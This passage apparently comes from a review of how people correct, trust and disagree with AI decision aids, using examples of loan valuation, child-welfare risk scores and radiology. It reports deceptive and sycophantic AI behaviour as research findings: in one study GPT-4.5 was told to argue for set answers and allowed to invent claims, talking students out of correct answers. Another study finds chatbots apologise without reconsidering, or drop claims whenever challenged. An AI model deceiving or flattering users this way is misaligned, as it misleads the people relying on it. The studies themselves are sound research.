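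The tasks probably explain much of the difference between these experiments. A student who steps through a calculation can check the arithmetic in each line. Someone who changes a defendant's age in the model's input learns how the model responds to age, but not whether this defendant will reoffend. As Fok and Weld would predict, interaction helped where it let people verify the answer.

### How a user's reasons enter training

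Even if the officer notices the logo, relabelling photographs won't help much if the labels were already correct, because the model gets the right answers by relying on the logo. The officer needs a way to mark the logo as irrelevant during training.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

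The first term is the usual penalty for prediction errors, where yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. In the middle term, Aₙⱼ is 1 if the user has marked input j of image n as irrelevant, and the derivative measures how much a small change to that input affects the output. The last term keeps the model's weights, θ, small.

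A toy version of the house classifier shows what the penalty does. Let c be 1 if the house looks well kept and −1 if it looks run-down, and let m be 1 if the photograph has a logo and −1 if it doesn't. The model adds these up with weights, and converts the total into a probability that the house is in good condition:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_c·c + w_m·m))

In training, every good house has a logo and no run-down house does. A model with weights of 1 for condition and 3 for the logo will give the same answers on these houses as a model with weights of 4 and 0, so the labels give no reason to prefer the second model. For two classes, the derivative with respect to the logo input m is w_m(1 − 2P), where P is the predicted probability that the house is good. For a well-kept house with a logo, the penalty on the first model is therefore (3 × (1 − 2 × 0.982))², or about 8.4.

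| | Mostly uses the logo (1, 3) | Uses only condition (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| P(good), well-kept house with logo | 98% | 98% |
| Prediction error on that photograph | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for using the logo, before multiplying by λ₁ | 8.4 | 0 |
| P(good), run-down house with logo | 88% | 2% |
| Prediction error on a copy of the first photograph without the logo | 2.1 | 0.02 |

With the penalty included, training will shift weight from the logo to the condition of the house.

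The last row shows another way to get the same result, the CAIPI method from *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018). CAIPI shows the user a prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If it is right for the wrong reason, the user marks the parts that shouldn't count, and the software adds copies of the example to the training data with those parts changed or randomised but the same label. A model that relies on the logo will get the copies wrong, so it has to learn something else. CAIPI only adds training examples, so it can work with any type of model, whereas the penalty needs a model whose output has a derivative.

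### Do the corrected models improve?

Models can improve a great deal when the corrections are perfect. Ross and colleagues put a grey square in the corner of images of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits, and penalising use of the square raised it to about 96%. In a similar test with pictures of clothing, Teso and Kersting raised accuracy from 48% to 82% by adding one altered copy of each training image. Using the penalty instead raised it to 85%, and adding more altered copies raised it above 85%.

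The researchers added those squares themselves and supplied correct markings for every training image, so no user had to find or mark them. Real users would mark far fewer images. In a simpler task, where either of two rules gave the right answer, Ross and colleagues could switch the model from one rule to the other by marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked images were enough if every round of training included some of them.

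The effect of altered copies also depends on the type of model. Teso and Kersting found that the copies had little effect on a standard classifier that spreads its weight over many features, but a clear effect on a version that favours a few. Neither method can supply missing information, such as the flooding in the cellar.

The best-known work with real users is *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015). In explanatory debugging, the system shows users which features it relied on, and they correct it by changing how much each feature counts. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Kulesza's group found that this improved people's understanding of the system and their ability to correct its mistakes. This is more direct evidence for letting users edit a model than any of the experiments in which people could only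 explore. But Teso and Kersting point out that such work used simple models like Naïve Bayes, a classifier that in effect gives each word its own weight, so a user can turn down the weight of a misleading word and know roughly what will happen. A neural network has no single weight for a logo, so correcting it takes something like the penalty or the altered copies.

Ross and colleagues also offer a method that does not depend on someone first noticing a model's mistake. Their software trains a model, marks what it relied on most, and trains another that has to rely on something else. After a few rounds, an expert can compare several models that are accurate for different reasons and choose one. With the grey squares, the second model was already as accurate as the ordinary network, though no person had marked anything. An officer might find it easier to choose between a model that relies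 on logos and one that relies on roofs than to become suspicious of a single model, but the researchers did not test this with users.

Honeycutt and colleagues found that making corrections can also lower people's trust in a system. Lower trust is appropriate if the errors remain, but if the corrections work, users may keep rejecting advice that has become reliable.

Showing users how the model's reasons change might help. Teso and Kersting gave 17 students three accounts of a model learning to classify tiny images, with the same predictions in each. Without explanations, 35% believed the model had learned the right rule. The share was 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and 12% when they never did. But the students watched someone else label the images, so the study doesn't show whether people who make corrections themselves regain their trust.

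### When the user's correction is wrong

Users can also introduce their own mistakes into a model. For example, an officer who marks a damp patch as an irrelevant shadow will train the model to ignore damp. Liu and colleagues found that, in the tasks about defendants, people who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name certain features as the main influences on their own predictions. These were age and type of offence in one task, and race and sex in the other. A tool for editing the model would let users build such priorities into it.

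Ross and colleagues came close to testing a mistaken correction in their task with two valid rules. Penalising the model for using the pixels behind one rule lowered its accuracy until it had enough examples to learn the other. Good guidance, by contrast, let the model reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000.

One safeguard is to reject any correction that makes the model less accurate on past cases, but this could lose good corrections, as CoExplain's retraining could. Ross and colleagues, discussing how to set the penalty strength λ₁, warn that accuracy is a poor guide when the data used to measure it contains the same misleading cue as the training data. The bank's old photographs all contain that cue, so the bank would need photographs from another source to check corrections.

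Because people's markings may be imprecise, Ross and colleagues penalise a marked feature instead of deleting it. The model can then keep using the damp patch if the evidence for it is strong enough. Teso and Kersting suggest giving altered copies less weight when the corrections may be unreliable, as with non-experts. In both cases, limiting the damage from bad corrections also weakens good ones.

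Another option is to question the user. *Talking Back* (2025) describes "skeptical learning", in which a system called Frank challenges a user whose new example seems to contradict an earlier one. If the officer labels a house run-down after labelling a very similar one good, the officer must reconsider and may withdraw, relabel or revise either example. *Talking Back* also discusses letting the user keep both labels and explain the difference, perhaps that one roof sags much more than the other. The system could then learn from that difference as well as from the labels.

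This should catch slips and inconsistencies, but not an error that an officer makes every time, because that officer's examples are consistent with each other. The chatbot that Xuan and colleagues tested might catch a different kind of mistake, by warning users before they base a correction on something the explanation doesn't show.

### Following one fault from start to finish

A decisive test would follow the same people through the whole process. Researchers would plant a misleading cue, such as the logo, in some models but not others. They would recruit people who know the subject and not warn them about the cue. One group would only read explanations and override individual outputs, a second could explore the model, and a third could mark features as irrelevant. A fourth would spend the same time labelling new cases, since extra labels might improve the model just as much.

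The researchers would record how many participants named the cue, how many marked it without also marking valid evidence, and how accurate the retrained model was on new photographs where the logo was absent or misleading. Participants would then use the model's advice on further cases, which would show whether they caught its remaining errors. Reporting only the final accuracy would not show which step failed. If 40% of participants noticed the logo, 75% of those marked it correctly, and retraining worked for 80% of those, only 24% of the faulty models would be repaired.

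Sound models matter just as much, because users may "correct" those too. Suppose 10 of a bank's 100 models are faulty. At the rates above, users would repair two or three of them. If one user in ten also saw a fault in a sound model, users would make unnecessary corrections to nine of the other 90. The benefit of editing would then depend on how much damage those corrections do, which researchers could measure by retraining the sound models with the corrections people made.

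## What happens when the user and the AI keep disagreeing

A disagreement between a user and a model is sustained if it remains after the user has read the explanation, or if it recurs in case after case. Suppose a loan officer reads the attribution for a house the model values at $420,000, checks the file and still thinks $380,000 is right, then disagrees in the same way about the next five houses on the street. The bank may take months to correct the model, or decide not to, and in the meantime the officer has to decide how to handle each new valuation.

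One side may have made an error. The officer may misremember what nearby houses sold for, or the model may undervalue large houses with extra bedrooms. One side may have information the other lacks, such as the officer's knowledge of the flooded cellar or the system's data on last week's sales. Or the two may be estimating different things. If the system estimates the price in an ordinary sale and the officer estimates what the bank would get in a quick sale after a default, $420,000 and $380,000 can both be right, and more evidence about the house won't resolve the difference.

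*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that different kinds of disagreement need different responses. People should investigate an uncertain fact, deliberate over competing proposals, and perhaps negotiate when their interests conflict. An attribution might help settle a question of fact, but it can't settle whether the bank should lend on quick-sale prices.

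### How often is the AI right when the two disagree?

Take the yes-or-no task again, predicting whether a house will sell for more than its asking price. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the officer 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 houses, we would expect:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 56 | 14 |
| Officer wrong | 24 | 6 |

They disagree about 24 + 14 = 38 houses, and the AI is right about 24 of those, or 63%. If a is the AI's accuracy and h is the human's, then

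share of disagreements in which the AI is right = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

An officer who always deferred to the AI would be right about 80 houses, and one who never deferred would be right about 70. An officer who always knew when to defer would be right about 94.

In practice, people and models often make mistakes on the same cases, so they disagree less. Per 100 houses, the AI is still right in ten more disagreements than the officer, because its accuracy is ten percentage points higher. If they disagreed on only 20 houses, the AI would be right on 15 of them, or 75%. So if both accuracies stay the same, the case for deferring to the AI in each disagreement is stronger when disagreements are rarer.

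But average accuracy is a poor guide when the officer knows a house well. If the officer is 90% sure, and is right 90% of the time when that sure, the formula gives the AI only a 31% chance of being right. The officer and the AI are equally likely to be right when the officer's confidence is 80%, the same as the AI's accuracy. So it was sensible for Cohen's students to adopt conflicting advice less often when they were confident, provided that their confidence reflected their accuracy.

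When a user has information that the AI lacks, the user can be more likely to be right when they disagree, even if the AI is more accurate overall. Suppose that on houses with flooded cellars the AI is right only 40% of the time, and an officer who knows about the flooding is right 85% of the time. They would disagree about 57 of every 100 such houses, and the AI would be right about six of those, so the officer should override it nearly every time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses the same logic for its benchmark, which follows whichever of the human and the AI has the higher expected payoff given the information available.

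Officers can find something special about almost any house, so they risk overriding the model too often. Even a real exception may not justify an override, because the model's inputs may already reflect it indirectly. For example, if a house sold for less five years ago because of flooding, and the model uses past sale prices, an officer who deducts another $40,000 for the flooding counts it twice.

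### What would an explanation have to reveal?

*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors should be able to understand how an AI reached its recommendation, so they can decide whether to keep or change their own judgement. But an explanation can help with that decision only if explanations of correct recommendations tend to look different from explanations of incorrect ones.

In the example, the AI is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements and wrong in 14. Suppose the officer finds what looks like a mistake in half of the explanations for wrong outputs and in a tenth of those for right ones.

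| | AI right | AI wrong | Chance the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer finds a mistake | 2.4 | 7 | 26% |
| Officer finds no mistake | 21.6 | 7 | 76% |

The officer should then override the AI after finding a mistake in its explanation and defer otherwise, which would raise accuracy from 80% to about 85%. If apparent mistakes were equally common in explanations for right and wrong outputs, the chance that the AI was right would stay at 63% whether or not the officer found one. With these accuracies, finding a mistake justifies an override only if mistakes are at least 1.7 times as common in explanations for wrong outputs as in explanations for right ones.

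The officer has reason to move towards the AI's estimate if they missed a relevant fact that they can confirm, such as planning permission for an extension, and away from it if an input is wrong or missing, such as the garden that turned out to be a paved yard. If the disagreement is about aims, the officer mainly needs to know what the $420,000 is an estimate of, which few attributions include.

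### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Many users who rarely learn the right answer seem to judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), 301 crowd workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their partners again. Most people felt confident about the first 20 cases. Participants saw predictions from one of three simulated models, which agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three models were right 70% of the time, and nobody received feedback.

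The three models made identical predictions in ten more cases, which were chosen because people were unsure about them. Participants whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to switch to its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. They also thought the model was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand.

Most people were wrong about six of the 20 confident cases, and so was the model that always agreed with the majority. The model that agreed with the majority least often had to be right about all six to be 70% accurate. It would therefore have been the most useful model on those six cases, but people relied on it least.

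How often a user and an AI agree is some evidence of the AI's accuracy. If their errors are unrelated, an officer who is right 70% of the time would disagree with a 90%-accurate AI about 34 houses in 100, and with a 60%-accurate one about 46. The officer would need to assess dozens of houses to notice that difference. An officer who is right only half the time would disagree about 50 in 100 however good the AI is, so the people who most need an accurate adviser are the least able to identify one this way.

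Telling people how accurate the model had been largely removed the effect. In a second experiment with 466 participants, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. Reliance then depended mainly on that figure instead of on agreement with the model. A bank could publish such a figure for its own system, but it could calculate it only after the houses had sold.

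### Arguing with an AI that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to resist an AI that keeps giving them bad advice. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

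In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Only some students learned the right answer after each question. Half of the students had a conversation, while the rest saw only a message stating which answer was correct. The table shows how many gave up their right answer.

| Feedback | AI's earlier record | After a conversation | After a bare message |
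|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Students who received feedback became much more sceptical of the AI that had misled them, but its record made no significant difference to students who received none. This fits Lu and Yin's results, because both versions of the AI agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, so students who judged the AI by how often it agreed with them had no reason to prefer either version. Jones and colleagues suggest that this balance may explain why their students learned less without feedback than people did in some earlier studies of advice.

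Students had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. In two earlier experiments, when the AI disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. They were confident about those questions, so they may have known enough to notice some of the false claims. When the researchers chose a final question that students were unsure about, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

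Even with feedback, students couldn't tell why the AI kept disagreeing with them. Those who had learned that it was usually wrong thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors and that someone had told it to mislead them. The distinction matters because better information may correct an adviser that makes honest errors but may only make one with a different aim more persuasive.

Comparing conversations with bare messages can't show whether conversation is worse than a static explanation, because the messages contained no reasons. The difference could come from the arguments, the exchange itself, or both. The AI these students faced was also instructed to win, unlike most decision aids.

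Feedback can also make people too sceptical. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They often chose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better. An officer who remembers the AI's 20 errors in 100 houses but forgets their own 30 will override it too often.

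### Overriding risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Experiments like these last an hour or less, but some workers disagree with the same system for months. In August 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports of possible abuse or neglect. Workers decided whether to investigate each report, but they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation if the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more.

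The county later found that a software fault had corrupted some of the model's inputs, often by replacing them with zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did over about 17 months.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases the system flagged for investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests the workers' concern was justified.

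The workers may not have known that anything was wrong with the scores. They could hear the call and look up the family's records, so they might have reached the same decisions about these cases without any score. But they did take the tool into account. Once they had it, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the highest-risk flag, up from 58%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed around 45%.

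Workers may also have had good reasons to override an accurate score. The score predicted events such as a child's removal from home, but workers also had to consider recent investigations, what the caller said and how many cases the agency could handle. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn against treating every override as a sign of distrust.

The tool gave a score without an explanation, and the researchers saw reasons for and against adding one. If the screen had shown the inputs, a worker might have noticed a zero where the family had a long history. But workers might also have trusted those inputs and stopped opening the original records, which would have led them to miss more children at risk.

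In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a similarly titled follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used a more robust statistical analysis and found a slight tendency towards automation bias where workers needed a supervisor's approval to override. Workers still made appropriate overrides in most cases, and racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in their decisions than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

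### Three radiology departments

Professionals can also respond to repeated disagreement by ignoring the AI. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists at an American teaching hospital for ten months and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. Radiologists in three departments formed their own opinion before looking at the output of an AI tool, which came without reasons. In each department, the tool's output conflicted with their opinion in most of the cases observed.

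Radiologists looking for lung cancer usually investigated when the AI tool disagreed with them. They zoomed in on the spot it had marked, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan, adjusted the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. One radiologist considered three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his report. These radiologists often changed their minds, and when they didn't, they were more confident in their original opinion.

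Breast radiologists mostly dismissed the marks after a brief look. "I blow so many things off," one said. Each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes per case. Many marks pointed to harmless tissue they had already considered, and years of this had convinced them that the tool wasn't worth their time.

The radiologists who estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays also had no consistent way of combining the tool's judgement with their own. In published tests, the tool's classification of "normal" or "abnormal" had matched radiologists' more than 95% of the time. At this hospital, its estimate of the exact age differed from the radiologist's in about two thirds of cases. Some of those differences may have been too small to affect the diagnosis, so a count of disagreements can make a tool look less useful than it is.

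The lung radiologists worked through their disagreements with the AI without any explanation from it, because they could examine the evidence themselves. A lung scan offers many views of a suspicious spot, while a bone-age X-ray is a single picture. The departments also differed in their workloads and tools, so the study can't show which factor made the lung radiologists engage. It also lacked the long-term health records needed to tell whether the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss the marks.

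The tools also stayed the same throughout the study. In the United States, a medical AI can't keep learning from its users after regulators approve it, and vendors need further approval for updates. Radiologists could therefore expect to keep seeing the same kinds of marks, however often they had correctly rejected them.

Both field studies followed people long enough to see disagreements recur, but neither tool explained its output. The studies therefore can't show whether months of reading static explanations would help people learn when a model fails or lead them to skip the explanations.

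### Compromise

Letting people adjust an output may end a disagreement without showing who was right. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people are more willing to accept an algorithm when they can make even small adjustments. A bank could apply this by letting officers move each valuation by up to $5,000. An officer who thinks the correct figure is $380,000 might then accept $415,000, but if the officer is right about the flooding, the valuation would still be $35,000 too high. The officer may feel better about the system, but the bank would learn almost nothing about the cellar. Yes-or-no decisions often have no middle option to agree on.

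### When the user challenges a language model

When a user disagrees with a chatbot, its reply may sound like a change of position even when it isn't. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, asked 14 language models 210 questions, then challenged each answer with prepared objections such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this." They used another language model to classify the 32,340 replies.

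The models validated the user, for example by apologising or praising the objection, in 85% of replies. But they kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. A third of replies contained an apology, and the model still kept its claim in 59% of those. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may mistake an apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered, though they did not test how users react.

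The models were usually right to keep their claims on factual questions, since about 96% of their first answers to these were correct and the objections contained no evidence. Alnasser and colleagues summarise other research that found less stable behaviour, including a 2024 study in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked only "are you sure?"

The share of replies in which a model dropped its claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but the range shows that users may learn little from an AI backing down. If a model drops its claims whenever anyone objects, its agreement is no evidence that the objection was sound.

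When users challenged advice, models often ended the argument by referring them to an outside expert or source. Such referrals appeared in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice. They may be prudent, but they don't help users who are already experts, such as doctors or lawyers.

The study tested only a single, unsupported objection. An officer who objects that the cellar floods every winter gives a reason, and a good system should give that more weight than "That's completely false". These results can't show whether the models would have given it more weight. Even if a chatbot accepted the point about the cellar, that would override the decision only in that one conversation.

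Mirsky and colleagues recommend more structured ways of working through disagreements. In formal argumentation, software records each claim, the evidence for it and the claims against it, then applies explicit rules to determine which claims stand. The system might support $420,000 with the prices of similar houses. The officer could object that those houses have dry cellars, and the system might respond with a record of drainage work last year. If the officer then showed that the cellar had flooded since then, the system's response would fail and the officer's objection would stand.

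Unlike a free conversation, this process would show exactly which fact the valuation depended on, and users could correct a premise and see the conclusion change. Language models could make such systems easier to use by turning ordinary sentences into claims. However, Mirsky and colleagues point out that the formal rules guarantee nothing if the model misreads or omits an argument. They also want these systems to show disagreements about values instead of forcing agreement. If the officer and the bank differ over how much risk to accept, the record should show that difference, and someone with the authority to decide should do so.
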